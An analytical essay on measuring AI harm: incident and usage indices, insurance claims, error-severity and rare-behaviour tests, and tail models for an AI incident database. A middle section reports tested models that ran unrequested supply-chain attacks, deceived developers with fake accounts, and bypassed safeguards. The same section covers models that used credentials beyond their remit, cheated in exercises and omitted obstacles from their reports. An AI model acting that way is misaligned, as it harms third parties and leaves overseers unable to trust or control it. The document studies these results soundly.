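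OpenAI's figures probably err the other way, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations. We can get a rough range by dividing the growth in each series by the growth in ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025. The AI Incident Database as a whole grew by 55%, which gives a ratio of 1.55/5.8 ≈ 0.27, while OpenAI's figures give 0.88. If public reporting became less complete and OpenAI's detection improved, harm per message fell by between 12% and 73%. This range also assumes that the database, which covers all AI systems, is a fair guide to ChatGPT.

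Company disclosures also include harms that the company prevented, such as uploads it blocked. Trout and colleagues argue that this inflates the incident index and makes their estimate of the decline conservative. But each series starts at 1 in 2023, so a constant share of prevented harms would cancel out, and the estimate is conservative only if that share rose.

The usage index may grow faster than opportunities for harm. Models that reason at length can use many times more tokens to answer one question, and Google adds more tokens by running AI on every search. Business spending may understate growth in use, because the price of a given level of performance has fallen.

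We can be fairly confident that publicly reported incidents grew more slowly than use. It is much less certain that harm per use fell by anything like 80%, and the index does not show why it fell. Trout and colleagues mention more reliable technology and users learning where AI works. New customers may also have brought easier or less risky tasks. Only the greater reliability is an effect of the systems themselves, and it combines capability with safeguards.

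### Are the largest losses growing?

The second conclusion, which Trout and colleagues call "signs of thickening tails", rests on examples. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025 a solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature that had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against chatbot developers, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

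More incidents should produce larger record losses. The incident index roughly quadrupled in two years, which would double the median record with a shape parameter ξ of 0.5 and quadruple it with ξ = 1 if the distribution of losses stayed the same. If public reporting became less complete, the true number of incidents grew by more than the index. If incidents had grown as fast as the usage index, the record would have risen about 4.4-fold with ξ = 0.5 and 19-fold with ξ = 1.

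The largest annual loss is also quite likely to rise two years in a row when incidents double each year. The third year then has a 4/7 chance of containing the largest loss of the three years, and the second year has a 2/3 chance of containing a larger loss than any in the first. The largest annual loss therefore has a 38% chance of rising both times, compared with 17% if the number of incidents stays constant.

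Volume cannot explain the whole difference between the examples. If the refund had cost $1,000, a $10 million loss would be 10,000 times as large. With ξ = 1, the number of incidents would have to grow 10,000-fold for the largest recorded loss to increase that much. But the refund was never the largest AI loss on record, and a list that began with the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes of 2016 and 2018 would not show harm rising from trivial to fatal.

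If the list included only systems built on language models, it would begin when those systems had few users and little responsibility, so almost any serious loss would set a record. The record also depends on whether copyright suits count. Trout and colleagues set aside suits worth billions of dollars, which concern how developers trained their models rather than what the models did in use. Including them would raise the record enormously without providing evidence about harm per use.

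The examples also mix actual losses with amounts claimed. PYMNTS reports that Wolf River is seeking at least $110 million, which may differ from what it lost or what a court would award. Trout and colleagues' estimate for the wrongful-death suits reflects how wealthy the defendants are and how young the people who died were. If courts become more willing to hold developers liable, insured losses could rise sharply even if chatbots cause no more harm than before.

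The most direct evidence about capability is that Anthropic's Mythos models, with their safeguards disabled or bypassed, found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with such a tool could cause much larger losses than one without it, so it is reasonable to expect capability to affect severity here. But this is evidence of what could happen, and it does not show that the distribution of actual losses has changed.

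The examples support the claim that people now use AI where mistakes can be expensive, but they are not evidence that ξ has risen. Incidents could become rarer while the tail of losses becomes heavier, as may have happened with nuclear accidents, but showing this for AI requires a complete record of large losses.

### One fault, many customers

Trout and colleagues' stronger argument for expecting large losses is that many businesses depend on the same few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on. A fault at one supplier can therefore affect thousands of businesses at once.

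To illustrate the effect of concentration, suppose 10,000 firms rely on AI, each provider has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a year, and such a fault costs each affected firm $50,000.

| | 30 equal providers | 3 equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that one fault affects | 333 | 3,333 |
| Loss from one fault | $17 million | $167 million |
| Expected faults per year | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Expected loss per year | $5 million | $5 million |

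With fewer providers, the average annual loss is the same, but losses are rarer and larger. An insurer with three providers in its portfolio needs far more capital than one with many, and is more likely to see several quiet years and conclude that the risk is low.

Volume affects shared faults differently from independent mistakes. If ten times as many firms use the same three providers, the number of faults stays at 0.03 a year, but each costs $1.67 billion. Incidents per use fall by 90%, the loss per incident rises tenfold, and the loss per use does not change. Growth in use could therefore produce both of AIUC's findings without a change in capability or reliability. This effect would matter for a list of the largest losses, but it probably isn't the main explanation for AIUC's incident index, which consists largely of separate complaints, bans and lawsuits.

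Shared faults can also make the tail of the loss distribution heavier as use grows, even if capability stays the same. A fault that reaches every customer costs more when there are more customers, while a wrong answer to one customer costs about as much as before, so the gap between ordinary and extreme losses widens.

Some features of the market limit this risk. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups work best when a service stops and are less useful when a model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, which Trout and colleagues say agents often do. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. There was no outage to trigger a switch to a backup.

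Researchers found most of the known security flaws in shared AI tools, and criminals have not exploited them on a large scale. Trout and colleagues think the risk of losses across many policyholders is currently low, or manageable by excluding it from policies, but they expect that to change quickly. The closest precedent involves ordinary software. They estimate that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 caused tens of billions of dollars in US losses, far more than any of their AI examples.

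### What claims data would have to show

To test for a heavier tail, an insurer would need every loss above a fixed amount, adjusted for inflation and dated by when the harm occurred. A simple measure is the share of losses above $1 million that also exceed $10 million, which would not change just because there were more independent incidents. If the tail follows a power law, this share is 1% with ξ = 0.5 and 10% with ξ = 1.

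The test needs a lot of data. If ξ rose from 0.5 to 1, an insurer using a generalized Pareto model would need about 200 losses above the threshold in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a rise from 0.7 to 1, it would need about 600. Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely, if ever, give exact costs, so the evidence would have to come mainly from insurers.

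Cyber insurance offers a partial model. *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes claims at the insurer At-Bay over more than 100,000 policy-years, where one policy-year is one policy in force for one year. Claims per policy rose by 7%, and the average claim reached a record $221,000. Reporting frequency and severity separately is a clear improvement on a raw count. However, a higher average could reflect either a general increase in costs or a heavier tail, and cyber claims are a poor substitute for AI claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 10,037 public cyber incidents to identify the kinds of loss that agents might cause, but does not use them to estimate how often agents will cause claims.

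Many insurance publications give only incident counts or note that incidents rose as AI advanced. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) cites data that AI incidents grew about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) links faster and larger cyberattacks to AI. Neither kind of evidence separates the effect of better tools from the effect of more criminals using them.

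The newest figures on AI losses, from the insurer Allianz Commercial in November 2026, are still small. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that Allianz is tracking claims worth millions of euros, from cases that could cost the industry around $100 million in total. AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses, but businesses rank it as their second-biggest risk, up from tenth a year earlier.

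Allianz believes that the confirmed losses are only a small part of the total. Hinton (2026) explains in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that insurers file many AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI's role. Better tracking will create the same false trend as better detection of agent incidents, unless insurers also relabel old claims.

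The labels would also need to separate kinds of loss. Allianz's cases include vehicle accidents that allegedly involved defective AI safety systems and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. A company can lose a lot of money by exaggerating what its AI does even if the system harms no one, so a tail of large losses that includes such suits partly measures corporate disclosure.

Finally, insurers' payments can understate or omit the largest losses. Trout and colleagues say that current AI policies often exclude large outages at model providers and have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Under a $20 million limit, a $200 million loss appears as a $20 million payment, and an excluded outage does not appear. An estimate of ξ from payments alone would be too low unless the model allowed for the limits and insurers recorded full losses, including uninsured amounts.

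## Language-model tests with the number of queries held fixed

Analysts who work from insurance claims, lawsuits or press reports have to correct for usage and reporting. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving several models the same queries, the same number of times, and scoring every response. Usage and reporting then cannot explain a difference between two models. The difference may still come from the scoring, or from safety training instead of capability.

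### Scoring how bad an error is

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored factual errors by severity, whereas most tests of factual accuracy count a wrong date and an invented court ruling as one error each. It put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A language model wrote all the questions, which cover eight fields, including law, biology and finance, at five levels of difficulty. The hardest include traps meant to make models confidently invent facts.

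Scores run from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. An answer scores 1 if it gets a detail wrong but is essentially correct, and 2 if it makes a substantive mistake that a typical reader would rely on, such as the wrong year for a major event. A 3 means the whole answer rests on a wrong central claim, and a 4 means the model invented much of it, such as a nonexistent statute. Two other language models judge each answer. If their scores are within one point of each other, the final score is their average. Otherwise a third judge scores the answer, and the final score is the median of the three.

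Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. Each additional point of severity divides that number by 10^b, so a smaller b means a heavier tail. The estimate uses only errors at or above a cutoff m₀, which an algorithm picks separately for each model:

b = 0.434 / (average severity − m₀ + 0.25)

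Here 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of e, and 0.25 is half a step on the scale. If the errors that score at least 2.5 have a mean score of 2.7, b is 0.434/0.45 ≈ 0.96, and errors become about nine times rarer with each additional point.

For earthquakes, the same formula implies a power law in the energy released, because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Severity scores have no such link to damage. Nobody has shown that a score of 4 represents ten times as much harm as a 3, and the scale has no score above 4. We therefore can't convert b into the shape parameter ξ of a generalized Pareto distribution for losses.

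### Severe errors per million queries

The study also reports how many errors of each severity to expect per million queries. These rates are the proportions in the first 4,000 or so questions, so they do not depend on a fitted curve.

| Model | Errors scored 3 or above, per million queries | Slope b |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62,742 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52,915 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 6,752 | 0.62 |
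| Gemma-3-27B | 5,801 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5,011 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4,261 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-14B | 4,260 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3,252 | 1.05 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 3,012 | 1.12 |

The two small models at the top made severe errors about 20 times as often as the two large ones at the bottom. Chance cannot explain this gap, although the lowest rates come from only 12 or 13 errors each. For Llama-4-Maverick, the 95% interval runs from about 1,700 to 5,300 per million.

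The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. For several models, mostly small ones, the second judge often failed to return a score. An answer that gets a 3 from one judge and a 2 from the other averages 2.5 and does not count as severe, but an answer that gets a 3 from the only judge to score it does. Small models would therefore have more answers counted as severe even if the answers were of the same quality.

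The absolute rates are certainly higher than they would be in ordinary use. Most of the models made an error in more than half of their answers, because many of the questions are deliberately difficult. The judges are also too harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers, the reported accuracy figures imply that the judges scored nine answers at 3 or above, and that the human rater agreed on two of them. The ratios between models may be wrong too, because the judges were not equally harsh on every model. In a separate check of answers scored 2, the share that deserved a much lower score ranged from 15% to 55% across models.

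Wang's main claim is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models have similar error rates but clearly different slopes, b. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 59% of answers but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. DeepSeek's lower slope implies a much heavier tail, yet the two models made severe errors at the same rate, and Ministral had slightly more errors scored 3.5 or above. In the results for all 10,000 questions, the algorithm fitted DeepSeek's slope to every error and Ministral's only to those scored 2.5 or above, so the two slopes describe different parts of the distribution.

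The relationship between model size and slope also depends on the cutoff. With the automatic cutoffs, larger models tend to have heavier tails (a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and b, among 14 models that use all their parameters for every query). A smaller set of human ratings gives −0.86. With the cutoff fixed at 1.5 for every model, the correlation becomes +0.84. Wang's interpretation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but that a larger share of their errors are catastrophic fabrications. Even if so, larger models could still produce fewer catastrophic fabrications in total, because they could make fewer errors overall. The rates per million are a better guide than b to which model is safer to use.

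Wang found little change between model generations. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, at 27 billion parameters, b fell by 0.04 (95% interval −0.16 to +0.08), and from DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2 it rose by 0.01 (−0.06 to +0.07). These changes differ from those in the table because Wang used the same cutoff for both models in each pair. Severe errors fell from 27 to 23 for Gemma and from 20 to 17 for DeepSeek, about 15% in each case, but with such small counts the study could easily have missed an improvement of a third.

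Wang also fitted b to each model's errors on easy questions and used this slope to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, and the other 17 were all too low. The slopes were about the same for easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Wang therefore warns against using b to extrapolate. An analyst who estimates the tail from routine use of a model could likewise underestimate severe errors once people give the model harder work.

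### From a small test to the worst of many queries

A test can also be too small to reveal a failure. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 queries will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000, and popular models receive billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurred.

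Their method relies on variation in a model's responses to the same query. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour on a single attempt. A query that produces it once in 10,000 attempts has a p of 0.0001, and will almost certainly look harmless to a tester who tries it once. Measuring p for every query in a test shows how close the model came to producing the behaviour.

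The researchers convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which has no upper limit, whereas p cannot exceed 1. Extreme value theory says that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that these scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the tail is exponential, as in a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest score by about the same amount. In terms of p, this means

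−ln p(n) = K × n^(−s)

where p(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds. It is also the forecast for the worst of n queries. To estimate the constants K and s, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

In a hypothetical example, researchers test two models on the same 1,000 queries. The first two rows of the table are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

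| Level of p that is exceeded by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 query in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1 query in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 query in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 260 |
| 1 query in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 21 |

For model A, p rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ in the first two rows. The exponent shrinks by a third, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. If the curve holds throughout the tail, the average query has about a 1.3 in a million chance of producing the behaviour, however many queries there are. The chance of at least one harmful response is then about 1% over 10,000 queries and 12% over 100,000, an increase due entirely to volume.

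At 100,000 queries, the chance is 12% for model A and 23% for model B. Volume cannot explain this difference because it is the same for both. In the 1,000-query test, A looked more dangerous because its most dangerous queries had higher values of p than B's. But B's risk rises faster among rarer queries, and even for A, about 90% of the risk comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that assumes a log-normal distribution.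 They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The errors were smaller in other settings. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for the key ingredient. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. They also forecast how often different instructions from app developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 for questions on which no instruction in the test had made the harmful answer more likely than not.

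These forecasts span up to about three orders of magnitude, from hundreds of queries to hundreds of thousands. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but checking this would be prohibitively expensive. The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test. ERRORQUAKE's predictions failed when the questions became harder, and forecasts of rare behaviour could fail for the same reason.

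### Newer and older models under the same conditions

Besides giving wrong answers and dangerous instructions, an AI agent can take harmful actions that nobody requested. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models for such actions and compared the results (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). It told each model to complete a cybersecurity test in an environment simulated entirely by language models.

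GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the still older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people depend on. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts that disputed correct security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and in some runs it treated this as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

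A completed attack requires a model both to attempt one and to succeed. The rates AISI observed would result if Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Astra completing nearly all of its attempts and Sol about a fifth. GPT-5.5's rate of zero may likewise reflect a lack of skill as much as greater restraint. AISI reports that Astra also carried out more unsanctioned attack activity overall, so a greater tendency to attack probably accounts for part of the difference. Whatever the cause, an owner of the targeted software would face more successful attacks per run from Astra.

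OpenAI's own results go in the other direction. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI simulated ordinary work by its coding agents and counted 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 by Sol. If Sol did the same number of tasks, Astra's rate was 53% lower (95% interval 30% to 69%). Astra's violations included using a service credential to read Slack messages and changing a script to bypass a safeguard on live systems. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, even though it had fewer serious violations in total. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

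Rates of cheating show no clear trend. AISI gave five models the same hacking exercises, with limits on the methods allowed, and all five broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 11% to 14% for three successive OpenAI models. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1% and 7.8%.

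| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in hacking exercises | 14.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% | – |
| Unrequested supply-chain attacks (simulated) | – | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Serious violations in simulated office work | – | – | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Takeover of a protected network, on request | – | – | 0% | 100% |

The last row measures what a model can do when someone asks for an attack. AISI built a well-protected simulated company network and told each model to gain control of the network's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The later GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, in a median of 15 hours, down from 43, and at a cost of $168, down from $429. An unrequested attack by either Astra model could therefore reach systems that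 Sol could not.

These results are compatible. Greater capability can reduce mistakes and misunderstandings, which probably cause many violations in routine work. It also enables a model to complete a long attack, which matters mainly where an attack would help with the task. Whether harm per task rises or falls overall then depends on how often people give a model each kind of task. Suppose that a share w of tasks resembles AISI's simulation and the rest resemble OpenAI's. The total rate is higher for Astra than for Sol if

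w × (29.2% − 6.3%) > (1 − w) × (0.13% − 0.06%)

which is true when w is above about 0.3%, or one task in 320. If a supply-chain attack does ten times as much damage as a typical violation, one task in about 3,200 is enough. The calculation takes both sets of rates at face value, which is generous to the simulations, but it shows how a model could behave better in nearly all of its work and still cause more harm in total.

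Successive models also differ in their safety training, so capability may not be the cause of the difference in any of these tests. OpenAI reports that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. This is some evidence that more capability need not mean more violations. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test. thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that similar scores may conceal worse behaviour, because tests become more misleading as models recognise them more often.

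### From test rates to real harm

AISI also considers the main limitation of its September results to be that a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently. The direction of the bias is unclear, because a model might attack if it infers that nothing is real or hold back if it infers that someone is watching. An earlier incident shows that unrequested attacks can happen outside simulations. AISI had run one security challenge 122 times across several models with access to the live internet, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Several actions can come from one run, so these totals do not give a rate for each model.

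None of these tests measures damage. A wrong legal citation is harmless if a lawyer checks it and very harmful if a court relies on it, but ERRORQUAKE gives it the same score in both cases. OpenAI's tests of replies about self-harm don't record what happens to the user afterwards. A simulated attack can't show how many companies would have installed the malicious code before someone noticed.

AISI switched off OpenAI's classifiers for blocking cyberattacks so that it could measure what the models attempt, but real users get the model with the classifiers on. The classifiers would have to stop 78% of Astra's attacks to bring its rate of completed attacks down to Sol's unprotected 6.3%. They may stop far more, but AISI warns that other protections, such as isolating a model and monitoring it, could become less reliable as models improve. The simulated company had no security staff to respond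 to an intrusion, and a faulty router setting gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. On the other hand, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have made the attacks more successful.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A fixed list of queries cannot include the ones that people will write after they learn what works. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. A real attacker who finds a promising query will try variations of it, which could make the worst query in use far more dangerous than forecast from a random sample.

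Fixed-query tests also leave out the extra and more valuable work that people give to a better model. If the tests separate capability from safety training, they can estimate β in the count regression for the tasks they include, but not θ, the effect of capability on use.

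## Fitting a tail model to an AI incident database

Tests with fixed queries don't measure real damage or changes in use, so an analyst also needs records of actual harms. No published study appears to have fitted a tail model to AI incidents with separate terms for capability and usage. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. The database studies they review cover recurring types of harm, gaps between the risks developers expect and the harms that occur, and patterns in how organisations respond.

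Malavasi and colleagues fitted the right kind of model, but to dollar losses from cyber events. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) starts from a known distribution for a conventional machine, such as a warehouse robot, and replaces a small share ε of its outcomes with draws from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Experts choose ε and the shape parameter ξ, then revise them as incidents arrive, so the tail begins as an assumption rather than an estimate. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that analysts need such assumptions because AI catastrophes are too rare to show how strongly extreme losses cluster. Analysts therefore have to calibrate their models on cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates.

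MIT's AI Incident Tracker is the obvious dataset for a first attempt, because it rates severity.

### Ratings are not amounts

An export of the tracker from 10 June 2026 contains 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories. The export also gives the year, the alleged developer and deployer, and the number of people involved. The ratings run from 0 to 5, but MIT describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so an analyst first has to decide what a 0 means.

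Most of the ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. According to MIT, just one incident is rated above 1 for direct environmental damage.

A GPD describes amounts, such as dollars above a threshold. The ratings only put incidents in order, and any numbers an analyst assigns to the levels determine the answer. Suppose that each level is five times as rare as the one below it:

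| Numbers assigned to levels 1 to 5 | Implied shape ξ |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.43 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 1.43 |

Every row uses the same incidents, but the tail ranges from thin to so heavy that the mean is infinite. (The calculation ignores the upper limit at level 5, which would push a fitted shape below zero.) The weights from 1 to 50 that Abraham and colleagues gave to driverless-car incidents are just as arbitrary.

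### How the Lorenz-zonoid study treats the ratings

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed this export in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* and tried to avoid assigning numbers to the levels. They first calculated a score, AIH, for each category of harm from the share of incidents at or below each level and the level's rank. A higher score means more incidents lie towards the severe end. Malicious content has the highest score for direct harm (0.359) and environmental harm the lowest (0.250).

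The score does not fully avoid the problem, because it still treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score and describes it as a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks. On the tracker's scale, it appears to equal (average rating + 0.5)/6.

For their main analysis, Giudici and colleagues treated a 0 as no recorded harm and counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They used a Lorenz zonoid to show how unequally the incidents are distributed among the five levels. The zonoid extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality, to several variables at once. The distributions are most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms, which the study suggests may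 deserve closer examination.

However, a distribution can also be concentrated because nearly everything in it is negligible. The study's distance-based index is 0.4612 for environmental harm, almost the same as the 0.4619 it would be if every incident had a rating of 1 for all three kinds of harm. The study's other main index ranks the ten categories in exactly the reverse order of their AIH scores for direct harm. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, but the ranking is a poor guide to priorities. The analysis also doesn't address the effect of capability, since it includes neither time nor any explanatory variable.

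### Modelling the chance of a high rating

A regression can use the order of the ratings without assuming distances between them. The ordered logit model sets

log[P(rating > j) / P(rating ≤ j)] = bx − τⱼ

where x is a covariate and each cut-off τⱼ separates two adjacent levels. *Large Language Models for Injury Surveillance* (2025) uses this model for reports of e-bike accidents in two US databases. It merges seven levels of severity into three in one of them, partly to make the two comparable.

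Merging severity levels is reasonable for studying typical injuries, but it discards the distinctions among the most severe incidents that a tail model needs. The standard model also assumes that x multiplies the odds of passing every cut-off by the same factor. To test whether capability affects the worst incidents more than moderate ones, an analyst should estimate b separately for each cut-off. If b is larger for ratings above 3 than above 1, incidents are shifting towards the top of the scale.

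As with the sizes of bank losses, growth in independent, similar uses does not change the chance that an incident is severe. But a change in reporting can change the share of recorded incidents that are severe. If journalists cover fewer small AI failures, that share rises even if no more severe incidents occur.

Very few incidents have the highest rating. If the ten incidents rated 5 for direct financial harm were split equally between two periods with the same usage, the estimated ratio of their incident rates would be 1, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.5.

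The ratings are also unreliable. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in ten categories. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard. MIT also warns that models can cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale.

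Errors of this kind make changes look smaller than they are. If the true share of severe incidents doubles from 2% to 4%, but the model also wrongly rates 2% of the other incidents as severe, the recorded share rises by only half, from about 4% to 6%. MIT plans to rate the whole database again with a different model and revised instructions. An analyst should use one version of the ratings throughout, because mixing versions would create a false break in the trend.

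### Coding deaths, dollars and people

Researchers could fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) if they recorded the size of each harm. MIT's tracker already has some of this information, because it identifies incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people were harmed or exposed to risk. MIT reports that high-severity incidents exposing over a million people increased dramatically in 2024. A tail model should use the number of people harmed, because the number exposed is closer to a measure of usage.

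Researchers may not need exact loss amounts. If they know only that a loss was between a and b, they can use the probability of that range in the likelihood, G(b) − G(a), where G is the GPD's cumulative distribution function. But wide ranges discard a lot of information. For a power law, sorting losses into tenfold bands keeps about half of the information about the shape when ξ is 0.8, and about a fifth when ξ is 0.5.

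The levels of a severity scale could serve as bands if they had fixed limits. MIT FutureTech used such a scale in an expert survey, with level 5 starting at a million deaths or an economic collapse costing $100 billion. Ten incidents in the tracker already have a 5 for direct financial harm, so its levels can't have the same limits unless the ratings are badly wrong. But Mylius says the tracker's scale has quantifiable criteria, so its own limits might be usable within a single category.

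| | Chance of a high rating | Coded amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Usable incidents | Nearly all 1,498 | Those with a known loss or number of victims |
| Meaning of a capability effect | Change in the odds of passing a level | Change in the frequency or size of losses |
| Estimates beyond the worst recorded incident | Impossible | Possible, but uncertain |
| Main source of error | Inconsistent ratings | Missing or disputed amounts |

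The best plan is probably to use both ratings and amounts. The rating model can cover the whole database, while researchers code amounts for every incident rated 3 or higher in one category, such as financial loss. They should also code a random sample of the lower-rated incidents and give it more weight, since the language model will have rated some severe losses too low. Dollars and deaths need separate models, because combining them requires putting a price on a life, and that price would affect the tail.

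### Where each covariate belongs

With amounts coded, the analyst can adapt the tail regression used for bank losses. Let U be usage, C capability, M media attention and S the number of customers who depend on the system involved. A simple starting point for one type of harm is

log λ = log U + a₀ + a₁C + a₂M

log σ = b₀ + b₁C + b₂ log S

with ξ constant.

| Covariate | Rate λ | Scale σ | Shape ξ |
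|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Offset | Only through customers sharing a system | Leave out |
| Capability | Include | Include | Test separately |
| Attention | Include | Leave out if the threshold is high | Leave out |
| Degree of automation | Include | Include | Leave out |

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each incident should be matched to the score of the model involved, not the best model available that month, since many people use older or cheaper models. Systems that generate video, voices or images need their own measure of quality, because an index of reasoning and coding ability is a poor guide to how convincing a cloned voice is.

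The usage index from Trout and colleagues could provide U for the industry as a whole, but comparing developers requires usage data for each one. S belongs in the scale equation because a single fault causes a larger loss when more customers share the system. A general measure of AI news is a better measure of attention than searches for the harm itself, as with deepfakes. Attention can bring in more small cases, so the threshold should be high enough that journalists would probably report any loss above it.

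Automation matters because people may let a more capable system act without approval. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation) × expected severity of harm

Greater capability may reduce the first factor while encouraging automation that increases the second. Automation also seems to affect severity, although the formula assumes it doesn't. In the example given with the formula, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 before staff stopped it, and a quicker human check would have reduced the loss. Automation therefore belongs in the scale equation as well. Since it is partly a result of capability, the analyst should fit the model both with and without it, as with usage.

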